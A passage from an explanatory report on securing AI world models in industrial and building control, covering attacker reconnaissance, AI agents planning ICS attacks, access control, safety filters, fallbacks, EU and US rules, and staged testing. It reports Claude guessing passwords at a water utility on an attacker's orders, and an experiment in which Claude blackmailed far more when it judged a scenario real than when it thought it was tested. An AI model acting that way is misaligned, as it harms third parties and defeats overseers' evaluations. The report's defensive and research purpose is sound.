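Operators try to avoid damaging their equipment, so their records contain few examples of damage. The data used to train a model on a refrigeration plant's normal operation might include no case of liquid reaching a running compressor, and the model's prediction of the result would be a guess. Tran cites an analysis of driving and robot world models in which some predicted collisions had no visible effect. An attacker who searches such a model for the most destructive action may also find an error in the model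 instead of a weakness in the plant, as ordinary planners sometimes do.

The attacker still has to explore the real network to find the right controllers and get past their protections. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this long reconnaissance gives defenders time to find intruders. In the Triton case, Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 possible signs of the attack before the August shutdown and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. An attacker with a copied model could leave fewer signs, because rehearsing an attack on a separate computer leaves no trace at the plant.

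The operator can also use a model to rehearse attacks. Engineers could use it to find harmful combinations of commands and decide which fixed limits would block them. Readings that differ from the model's predictions could also reveal an intrusion. The operator has the correct labels and current settings, and can check important predictions on the real equipment. This gives the defence a considerable advantage if staff have time to use it. Staff would need to protect the results, since a list of the most damaging commands would be more useful to an attacker than the model itself.

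### What attackers are learning

Some intruders are already collecting the information that a plant model would need. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that several groups have begun mapping control loops, which are the sensors, controllers and equipment that together regulate a process. They look for engineers' computers and copy configuration files and alarm data. One group, Kamacite, spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure.

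Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for such networks. Lee does not report that any of these groups trained a world model. Configuration files and alarm data would help an intruder plan an attack by hand, and could also supply the labels missing from a stolen model.

Recent research on AI hacking of industrial systems mostly concerns language-model agents, which read documents, write code and operate software tools. Such an agent can explain what a pump does without having a model that predicts how a particular plant will respond to that pump. An agent could in principle use a world model to test its ideas, but the results below do not show an agent doing this.

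*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
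|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or, for example, refusals to help. The models were given the target information, and they planned attacks but did not carry them out. The researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos expects that better tools could have raised the scores. According to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, Frenos sells simulated attack testing for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

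AI agents have also operated physical equipment in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested agents on industrial systems they had not seen before. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. This is not comparable to the almost one year that the Triton attackers needed to reach their target, because those attackers were trying to stay hidden in a working refinery.

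Other tests showed that Anthropic's language model Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

Attackers have also started using language models against real industrial targets. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The agencies said the hackers were conducting reconnaissance and developing attack capabilities.

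Help Net Security reports that in an earlier intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker was looking for data to steal when Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as an important target. The attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, and Claude tried to guess passwords, but the utility's passwords were strong enough to keep it out. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

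## Access control and independent limits on commands

Access control limits who can reach a system and what they can change there. Strong passwords, like those in Monterrey, are one form of it. A world model needs more access control than a fixed controller because an intruder can alter the model's behaviour through its data and files as well as its commands. Access control sometimes fails, so the equipment also needs limits that still apply when the model's proposals are wrong.

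### What the agencies ask for

CISA and eight partner agencies published principles for AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The principles are voluntary for operators and cover machine learning in general, including world models.

CISA asks operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, it advises them to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to record the AI's inputs and outputs. They should test the AI away from the working plant and decide in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the plant goes back to its older controls. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

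For suppliers, CISA recommends that operators write their demands into the contract:

- a list of the product's software components, and details of where its AI models are hosted
- a warning if the supplier finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- clear rules on what the supplier may do with the plant's data
- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features off

CISA also tells operators to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. During an attack, an operator often wants to cut that connection first, and a planner that runs only in the supplier's cloud would then stop working.

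The guidance gives no figures for how much any of these steps reduces the risk. It also recommends tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but says that whether these tools are good enough for industrial use is an open question.

Two later guides cover networks and access in more detail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* in January 2026, and US agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026. "Zero trust" means checking every request for access, even from inside the network, because an intruder may already be there.

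### From an inventory to network zones

A hospital might want a world model to plan its heating and ventilation. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) suggests that hospitals use the joint guidance for this kind of equipment.

The hospital starts with an inventory of its devices and the connections between them. NCSC warns that diagrams can miss connections, such as an unsecured radio link. Software that scans a network for devices can knock old ones offline, so CISA generally prefers tools that only monitor traffic. The inventory should also include the model's outside data, such as weather forecasts and electricity prices, which an attacker could forge.

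An inventory can reveal connections that should not exist. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices did not need to be online, used default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment.

Next, the hospital divides its network. In IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control system security, a zone is a group of devices with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The hospital could put the ventilation controllers in one zone, the alarms and emergency cut-offs in another, and the model's training data in a third. The conduit into the ventilation zone might accept only temperature targets and fan speeds within a fixed range, and no conduit would lead from the model to the alarms.

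The standards also define four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The hospital would assess the risk to each zone and choose a level to match, so the ventilation of an isolation ward could get stronger protection than the lights in the lobby. A high level doesn't show that a model's predictions are right, because the model could still have learned from false records.

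If the model only advises staff, it doesn't need a connection back to the equipment. The ventilation system can send its readings to a copy of the plant's database in a buffer network, and the model can read that copy. A data diode can physically carry data in only one direction, so a configuration mistake can't open a path back to the equipment. An engineer reads the model's advice and enters any change by hand.

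In this arrangement, an intruder who takes over the model can still give bad advice or steal the exported data, but cannot command a fan. The NCSC advises against adding a second diode in the opposite direction and using software to coordinate the two, because that would recreate a two-way connection.

Closed-loop use removes this protection because the planner's commands have to reach the equipment. NCSC says monitoring and analysis systems should have no direct control over equipment. The hospital would therefore have to treat a closed-loop planner as a control system and protect it like the other controllers. It could still keep the training computers and staff dashboards outside the control zone.

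### Separate identities and permissions

Every person, sensor and software service should have its own identity, so that the hospital can trace each action and disable one account without affecting the others. CISA asks that logs clearly distinguish the AI from ordinary users and machines.

Each identity should have only the permissions its work requires, a principle called least privilege. For a world model, it makes sense to separate four permissions.

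| Permission | Who needs it | What an intruder with only this permission could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read plant data | The planner, analysts | Learn the building's routines |
| Write training data | The service that records sensor readings | Insert false records, which affect the equipment only if someone approves the resulting model |
| Approve a model | An engineer who cannot edit the training data | Release an untested or outdated model |
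| Send commands | Duty operators, and the planner in closed-loop use | Move equipment within its fixed limits |

In the warehouse example, the contractor's false records affected the robots because the company installed the retrained model without an independent test. An engineer with sole authority to approve models could have sent one loaded robot round the tightest turn first and seen the crate fall.

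Permissions can also apply to single data points. CISA describes controllers that set separate read and write rights for each point. The planner could then read the air pressure in an isolation room but not change the target pressure.

The supplier should connect only during agreed maintenance periods, through a jump host that requires a second proof of identity. If the supplier needs two hours a month, the connection is closed more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a stolen password could still wait for the next session, so the hospital should also record what happens in each one.

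Staff still need access during an emergency, even if the login server has failed. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that bypass the normal checks. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

Updates need two digital signatures, one from the supplier and one from the hospital to show that its engineer tested that version. Controllers should reject files that lack either signature, but this check has to be switched on, and it was off at the Polish wind and solar farms.

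A query limit slows down someone who wants to copy the model. At 300 queries a day, an attacker who needs 100,000 answers would take almost a year. The limit would not protect the simple room model, which an attacker can work out completely from two well-chosen queries. It should apply to outside accounts but not to the planner, which may need extra predictions in an emergency.

For each decision, the log should record the model's version, inputs and prediction, the proposed command, and the command the equipment received. CISA recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the control network with no connection back, and the same arrangement would suit the model's log. Copies stored elsewhere would have survived the resets that erased evidence in Poland.

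### The case for visibility first

Lee argues that operators should be able to see what is happening on their control networks before letting AI take part in control. Lee says boards and investors are pushing companies to adopt AI quickly, which leaves less time for testing and for checking new suppliers.

Lee describes two possible failures. In one, the AI market collapses and a supplier's product or data disappears overnight while a plant still depends on it. In the other, something goes wrong and nobody can tell whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a mistake, because the plant kept no suitable records. Lee wants companies to test AI as strictly as other control systems, install monitoring designed for industrial networks, and stay able to operate without AI.

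The main supporting figure comes from Dragos, the monitoring company that Lee runs. It reported that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Those organisations may also have had more staff and better backups, so monitoring probably does not explain the whole difference.

Past attacks better support the argument about missing records. After both the Triton attack and the attack on the Polish heat and power plant, staff first suspected an ordinary fault or mistake. If a learned planner had been in use, investigators in both cases would have had one more possible cause to rule out.

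Requiring full network monitoring before a site adopts AI would delay adoption at most sites, since few industrial networks have meaningful monitoring. A cheaper compromise is to monitor only the equipment that the model would control, and to have the model only give advice at first. The hospital could then compare each prediction with what happened and learn how large the ordinary errors are. CISA warns that such a baseline has to cover every way the plant operates. For the hospital, that means collecting data through at least one winter and one summer.

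### A filter between the model and the equipment

A safety filter checks each proposed command and changes it if it would bring the equipment too close to a fixed limit. One common type uses a function h that measures the remaining margin. It is positive while the equipment is inside the limit and zero at the limit itself. The filter chooses the command nearest to the model's proposal such that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

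Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the margin a single step may use up.

Suppose a room must stay at or below 26 °C. The margin is h = 26 − T, where T is the temperature, so at 24 °C it is 2 degrees. With γ = 0.5, at least half the margin must remain after the next step, so the temperature may not exceed 25 °C. If the room reaches each limit, the next two are 25.5 °C and 25.75 °C, and the temperature can approach 26 °C but never pass it. A γ of 0.1 would allow only 24.2 °C at the first step, while a γ of 1 would allow 26 °C immediately.

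To apply this, the filter must predict what each command would do. Suppose the room from the first section, with a target of 22 °C, is now at 24 °C and would cool to 23.8 °C by itself. A heating push of 1.8 from a corrupted planner would bring it to 25.6 °C, so the filter reduces the push to 1.2, which gives exactly 25 °C. If the planner proposes cooling, the filter passes the command unchanged.

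The filter should not get its prediction from the world model it checks. Liu and colleagues warn that a corrupted model in this role produces "a false certificate of safety". A simple equation with fixed numbers is safer if engineers allow for its errors. If the real room keeps 95% of its excess warmth at each step and the filter's equation uses 90%, a planner that always commands full heating could push the temperature to about 26.4 °C. Setting the filter's limit at 25.6 °C would keep the real room at or below 26 °C.

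A filter protects only against the dangers that its designers put into h. In the warehouse, a speed limit of 2 metres per second did not stop the crates from falling at 1.5. A filter based on sideways acceleration would have worked, using

h = 2 − v²/r

Limiting sideways acceleration to 2 metres per second squared keeps the speed below about 1.41 metres per second in a turn with a radius of 1 metre. The limit would have to come from a physical test, because the contractor had altered the logs.

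Slow damage, like the wear on the simulated heat pump, needs a different kind of limit, such as a cap on daily starts or total running time.

### Why the limit needs its own sensor

The filter's calculation is reliable only if its temperature reading is accurate. Suppose the room is at 24 °C, but an attacker forges a constant reading of 22 °C and the planner outputs a heating push of 1.8 at every step. The filter calculates a margin of 4 degrees and a next temperature of 23.8 °C. It approves the full push each time because 23.8 °C is below the 24 °C it would allow.

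| Step | Real temperature with a genuine reading | Real temperature with a forged reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.0 °C | 24.0 °C |
| 1 | 25.0 °C | 25.6 °C |
| 2 | 25.5 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 3 | 25.8 °C | 28.3 °C |

If the forgery continued, the room would eventually approach 40 °C, and the filter's records would show no violation.

A separate cut-off can stop this, such as a thermostat with its own sensor and wiring that interrupts the heating at 26 °C. The cut-off should accept no commands from the network, so that an intruder who controls both the planner and the filter cannot change its limit.

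The logic of an independent limit should be simple enough to test completely. An engineer can test a device that compares one temperature with one limit by warming the sensor and watching the heating stop, but nobody can test a neural network on every possible input. Triton showed the danger of complicated safety equipment that accepts new programs over a network. If the hospital needs programmable safety controllers, it can follow CISA's recommendations to separate them from the ordinary controls and require a second proof of identity for changes to critical programs. Many plants already use physical access as the second proof.

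An independent sensor can break or sit in the wrong part of the room, and someone could deliberately shut off the heating by holding a heater next to it. Losing heat would be a nuisance in an office but could be dangerous in a ward for newborn babies, so the cut-off there might switch the heating to a low fixed setting instead.

A filter can also have no acceptable command to pass on. If the chiller in a hospital's server room fails, the temperature may exceed the limit at every setting. The hospital then needs an alarm and a plan for what takes over.

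### Fallback without switching everything off

Turning off the model is usually safe if another controller takes over at once, but turning off the equipment may be unsafe. An isolation room, for example, needs its fans running to keep contaminated air in.

On a grid, disconnecting a line because its controller seems suspicious can overload the remaining lines. Keeping the last command in place can also be unsafe, because generators have to follow changes in demand.

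The right response also depends on where the intruder is. CISA suggests that shutting down can be sensible if an attacker has reached the safety network, since the operator then loses money but avoids an accident. If staff find the intruder only on a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may be able to keep running.

The hospital's first fallback could be the conventional controller that ran the building before the model. It should take over regularly as a test, for instance one day a month, because valves wear and rooms change use. It should not rely on the same sensors as the model.

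Manual operation is the next fallback, but few organisations can keep it up for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

Governments are asking for much longer periods without outside connections. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA asks for "weeks to months" in its version. An isolated plant can still use its local automation, so staff don't have to turn every valve by hand, but meeting these targets requires a local controller that works without the cloud.

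Small dependencies can make isolation fail. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* tells water utilities to remove any reliance on office IT that would break isolation, test their plans, and keep a paper copy of them. For example, a building controller that checks passwords with an office server might lock out its own engineers when the connection closes.

Cutting the connection also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, the head of Xage Security, makes this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Isolation would stop an attacker from sending new commands from outside, but any false records, backdoor or program set to run later would remain.

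NCSC explains that in a well-divided network, an operator can cut off one compromised supplier while the others stay connected. The operator can also keep a data diode running, so that staff elsewhere still receive readings from an isolated site.

### Restoring the model and its data

The hospital needs backups of everything that shapes the model's decisions, including the encoder, weights, training data, outcome scoring and planner settings. Restoring only the weights would not undo the altered energy penalty in the room example.

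The backups also have to go back to before the tampering began. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on the first of each month. An intruder starts altering records on 10 March, and staff find out on 20 June. The April, May and June models were trained on false records, so the hospital needs the model from 1 March and the data up to 9 March. If it deletes backups after 90 days, the oldest one left dates from 22 March and already contains false records.

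Intruders can stay hidden for much longer than this, as the Triton attackers did. Storing one offline copy from each season for several years would cost little for a model of a building, but could be expensive for a robot fleet that records video.

The ordinary controllers need backups too. CISA recommends backing up their programs, start-up values and records of which wire connects to which device. It also recommends keeping licensed copies of the engineering software on site, because staff may be unable to load a saved program without it. Some old devices have no backup function, so printed documents may be the only record of their configuration.

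Staff should practise the whole restoration on a test system. The restored March model will not reflect changes made to the building since March, so the hospital should use it only for advice until its predictions agree with new measurements from a trusted sensor.

### Cost, delay and old equipment

Many industrial devices are too old to check a password or a signature, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on every valve and pump having its own identity.

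Putting controls around the old device solves part of the problem. CISA suggests placing a modern gateway in front of the device to check who is sending each command before passing it on in the old format. The world model is new, so the hospital can require the model's software to support identities, signatures and logs even if the valves cannot. But the gateway checks only the commands that pass through it, so someone who connects a laptop to the old network behind it can still send commands.

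NCSC regards such arrangements as temporary and wants operators to set a date for replacing obsolete equipment. Replacement alone does not solve the problem. According to CISA, operators often leave security features turned off on newer equipment to make it easier to connect.

Security checks can also delay commands. A short delay could matter to a protective relay that has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, but not to a heating planner that acts every five minutes. On control networks, CISA generally prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. Both need digital certificates, but signed messages are still readable if a certificate expires, so the plant can keep running.

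Cost may be the harder problem. CISA acknowledges that monitoring a whole network can be too expensive, and advises operators to concentrate on the largest or most important parts. Changes also take longer than updates to office computers because each one has to pass engineering and safety reviews. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that operational resilience should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also recommends more funding for operators who cannot afford these protections.

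Some of the most useful steps are cheap. Taking a controller off the public internet and changing its default password costs far less than replacing it, and would have removed weaknesses that attackers exploited in the US water systems. A separate thermostat is also cheap compared with a ventilation system. A site that cannot afford the controls required for closed-loop use can use the model only for advice, behind a one-way link, and accept smaller savings.

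## Rules and tests before deployment

Neither EU law nor the main North American grid standards yet require testing a world model's predictions before the model runs a building or a power network. The EU has adopted this requirement for some of these systems, but it does not take effect until December 2027. For now, the binding rules mostly cover the machines, software and networks around the model.

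The table is current as of December 2026. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada.

| Rules | Status | Do they cover a world model? | Who must test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, if it is a safety component | The supplier |
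| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Yes, inside a robot or other machine | The manufacturer, and an outside body for some self-learning safety components |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Yes, if a company sells it as software or in a connected product | Usually the manufacturer |
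| NERC security standards | In force | Yes, if its failure could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes | The grid company, for security controls only |
| NIST's AI guidance | Voluntary | In general terms | Nobody |

### When the AI Act treats a model as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, check the training data, keep technical records and guard against attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Operators must assign competent staff to oversee the systems, and must keep logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would not be enough to trace an intrusion that lasted as long as the Triton attack.

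For infrastructure, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main gap is in harmonised standards. Under the law, a supplier who follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management.

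An AI system used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Since July, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amending regulation's explanatory text, optimising performance, saving effort or automating a task is not a safety function.

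This leaves the status of many world models uncertain. A grid planner sold as a way to cut costs has no safety function, but its failure could cut off power to people who depend on it, so it might qualify as a safety component under the second part of the definition. However, the AI Act's original explanatory text describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. On that reading, a world model that checks another controller's commands could be high-risk while the planner that issues them is not.

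In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on such questions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls them a "narrow gateway" because an infrastructure system has to meet several conditions at once. A planner for one hospital's ventilation would probably fall outside this category, since the hospital does not supply heat or power to the public.

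Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own products, so even a grid planner that qualifies as high-risk would not need an outside examiner. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometrics can currently require one.

Older designs are also exempt. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the start date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. A planner first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2035, provided its design had not changed significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model every month on local data would count as a significant design change. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

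### Robots, connected products and the grid

Robots come under the Machinery Regulation, which requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, although it is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

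In July the European Union exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety in Europe, points out that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full even though no AI standards exist under it yet.

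An assessment before sale would not have prevented the broken jars in the warehouse example, because the tampering came later.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, along with any cloud service from the manufacturer that a device needs to work. Manufacturers will have to design their products securely and supply security updates. The Act does not apply to a world model that a company trains only for its own plant, because the company is not selling it.

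Manufacturers must already send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A demonstration by researchers, such as Laflamme's takeover of the Unitree G1, would not trigger this duty without evidence of malicious use. Once the high-risk duties start, a supplier can also use its work under this Act to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

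NERC's standards bind the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid, not their software suppliers. A closed-loop planner would probably meet the 15-minute test in the table, but a model that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. The standards generally do not cover local distribution networks, where most car chargers and air conditioners are connected.

The NERC standards in force in 2025 required the most important control centres to test changes to their systems before relying on them, to confirm that security controls, such as restrictions on logins and network connections, still worked. The power-flow network that Parker attacked could pass such a test and still report an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was too low.

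### Gaps in the guidance

NIST publishes two voluntary guides, a general framework for managing AI risks and a companion profile for generative AI. Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, finds that the profile's sections on privacy, information security and suppliers are relevant to world models. But NIST wrote the profile mainly with language models in mind, and a person usually reads a language model's errors before they can affect a machine.

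A second gap concerns the simulation used to train a system. The US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, which is binding on the department's purchases, requires tests under attack, but Tran notes that it does not require anyone to check whether the training simulation was accurate. If a simulator wrongly shows crates staying on a robot at 1.5 metres per second, a robot trained in it will learn to drive at that speed, and a test in the same simulator will wrongly show that the speed is safe.

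Current world models do not produce simulations accurate enough to be trusted without checking. Tran cites an analysis in which no driving or robot model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria. Another study found almost no correlation between how realistic a generated video looked and how well it followed the laws of physics. Realistic-looking videos are therefore weak evidence for an inspector deciding whether to approve a simulator.

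Companies also have to work out which rules apply. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards relevant to AI in physical systems, most written for predictable equipment without AI. It recommends that regulators require resistance to deliberate attacks and hardware limits that work independently of the AI.

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) urge the United States to use established methods for introducing risky technology when it brings AI into critical infrastructure, before AI becomes so embedded that mistakes are too expensive to reverse. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting equipment to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. The building controllers that cannot distinguish forged messages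 from real ones show how long the effects of such decisions last.

The paper's recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental organisations are not binding. A recommendation would become a rule only if Congress, a state legislature or a regulator with the necessary powers adopted it. A utility could act sooner by writing the same requirement into its next contract with a supplier.

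### A staged approval

A hospital that wants a world model to run its ventilation could give the model authority in five steps. This sequence combines CISA's advice with measures named by Liu and colleagues, but none of the rules above prescribes it. The numbers are examples, which engineers would have to adjust to the danger.

| Step | What the model does | Example of a condition for moving on | Origin |
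|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Predicts the outcomes of past commands from stored records | Flags every recorded unsafe event | Measure from Liu and colleagues, step added |
| Hardware test bench | Commands real controllers connected to a simulated building | Flags all of 300 staged dangers; the fallback takes over in time | Testing away from the plant from CISA, recovery measure from Liu and colleagues |
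| Operation without authority | Receives live readings while the old controller runs the building | Over a winter and a summer, errors stay below 1.5 times those on the bench | Measure from Liu and colleagues, step added |
| Advisory use | Proposes commands to staff | Staff reject at least 27 of 30 deliberately bad proposals | Human approval from CISA, staff test added |
| Limited closed-loop use | Controls a few low-risk rooms within fixed limits | No unexplained breach in six months; every monthly fallback drill succeeds | Step and condition added |

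#### How often "safe" is wrong

Liu and colleagues say an evaluation should measure, among other things, how often a model predicts safety and the result is unsafe. The same model can look excellent or dangerous depending on the denominator used for this rate. Suppose a hospital replays 10,000 past situations, 50 of which were unsafe, and the model flags 40 of those 50 and calls everything else safe. The 10 it missed are about 0.1% of the situations it called safe, but 20% of the unsafe ones.

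Wrong "safe" predictions: 10 / 9,960 = 0.1%

Unsafe situations missed: 10 / 50 = 20%

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the hospital needs the second as well.

A perfect score on a few cases proves little. If the model's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent dangers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If the model catches all 50 recorded dangers, the hospital can therefore claim only that the model misses fewer than about 6% of dangers. To claim a miss rate below 1%, the hospital would need to test the model on about 300 dangers without a miss, and a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000. Few buildings have records of that many, which is one reason to use the test bench, where engineers can stage a stuck damper or a failed fan without risk to patients.

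These calculations assume that future dangers resemble the test cases, but an attacker will look for situations unlike those tested. For example, ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor that Shuai and colleagues planted in a driving model. The hospital should look separately at the results of tests with forged readings and altered inputs, and consider the worst result as well as the average.

Tran raises the possibility that a capable AI agent could also recognise a test and behave better during it. In an experiment by Anthropic, the language model Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, but in 6.5% when it thought it was being evaluated. The experiment used text-based agents, so it is weak evidence about a planner that only compares temperatures and energy costs. The result is more relevant if a general-purpose agent chooses the planner's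 goals.

#### How long recovery takes

Recovery time runs from the start of a fault or attack until the equipment is safe again. It includes noticing the problem, switching to the fallback and waiting for the fallback to take effect. How much time is acceptable depends on how fast the danger grows:

time available = remaining margin / rate of change

In this example, the server room and the office from the section on buildings are both at 24 °C, with a limit of 30 °C. At the warming rates calculated in that section, the server room reaches the limit 30 seconds after the cooling stops, and the office reaches it after 24 minutes. A fallback that takes two minutes would pass in the office but fail in the server room.

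The bench test should include an attack that hides itself. If the engineers announce the fault, the test measures only how fast staff can switch controllers, not how long they take to recognise an attack, which was the slower part in Poland.

#### What the steps cannot show

Replay can test a model only on commands that someone gave. This is a serious limit because a model can be far less accurate for untried commands, as Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues found with the one they tested. Running the model beside the old controller has the same limit, but it shows how the model handles live data, including weather not in the records and missing readings.

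The bench relies on a simulated building, so it could repeat the second gap that Tran describes. Engineers should build that simulation separately from the world model and compare it with measurements from the real fans and rooms. Liu and colleagues call the loss of performance outside the simulator "sim-to-real degradation", and the 1.5 in the table is one way to cap it.

The trial of advisory use tests the staff as much as the model, so it includes deliberately bad proposals. The trial software must keep these from reaching the equipment, even if the staff approve them.

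Retraining is the hardest part to fit into the test sequence. A hospital that retrains its model every month cannot run each version beside the old controller for a winter and a summer. It could keep one version for a year. Or it could repeat only the replay and bench tests after routine retraining, and run the full sequence only when the design, sensors or supplier changes. The second option keeps the model up to date but gives less protection against subtle poisoning like SWAAP.

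The EU's AI Act already allowed suppliers to test high-risk infrastructure systems in real conditions before approval. In July, the EU extended this to AI in many regulated products, subject to safeguards. For machinery, each member state can decide whether to allow such trials and must set detailed rules before allowing them.

### Should testing be compulsory?

People who would be harmed if a planner failed usually have no say in whether a company installs it. For example, a patient cannot inspect a hospital's ventilation, and a household cannot choose its grid operator's software. Their lack of choice is a strong reason to require tests before use, especially because one update can reach many sites before anyone notices a fault. The World Economic Forum says that companies invest far more in building these systems than in making them safe, and that safety "cannot be retrofitted".

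Opponents of compulsory testing can point out that the tests do not exist yet. Only one harmonised standard has been published, so an examiner would have little agreed basis for passing or failing a world model, and a certificate might reassure people without making them safer. A long approval process could also delay an urgent security update. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave EU institutions more time.

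Relying on existing sector rules would avoid some of this. Machinery inspectors know how robots injure people, and grid engineers know what a line can carry, whether or not a world model chose the command. Sector rules also spare companies from proving the same thing twice, which was the EU's reason for moving machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. But each sector's rules cover only that sector, and attacks often affect more than one. A building planner that starts thousands of air conditioners together could disturb the grid without breaking any building's temperature limits, and NERC's standards would not apply to the planner's supplier.

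The third approach keeps standards voluntary and makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It suits a technology that changes faster than committees can write standards, and it gives the supplier, who knows the product best, a reason to look for faults. Tran suggests that regulation may move this way, towards monitoring, recalls and liability, because some faults in world models show up only when a machine acts on a prediction.

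The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will strengthen this approach by covering software, including AI. People can claim for injuries and for damage to private property, but a factory cannot use the directive to recover lost production. Liability also depends on finding the cause, and if an attack erases records, a court may be unable to tell whether a defective model or a forged reading caused the harm. Even if a court held a small supplier liable for a regional blackout, the supplier could not pay for the damage.

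Liability is therefore reasonable for an office planner that can waste energy or make rooms stuffy, but it is a poor substitute for testing where a failure could kill someone or cut off a town's power. In those cases, the lack of standards for world models is a reason to delay compulsory tests of their predictions, but not tests of the equipment that limits what the models can do. Engineers already know how to check that a cut-off works at 26 °C and to time how long a fallback takes. Regulators could already require both tests before closed-loop use, whichever model makes the predictions.
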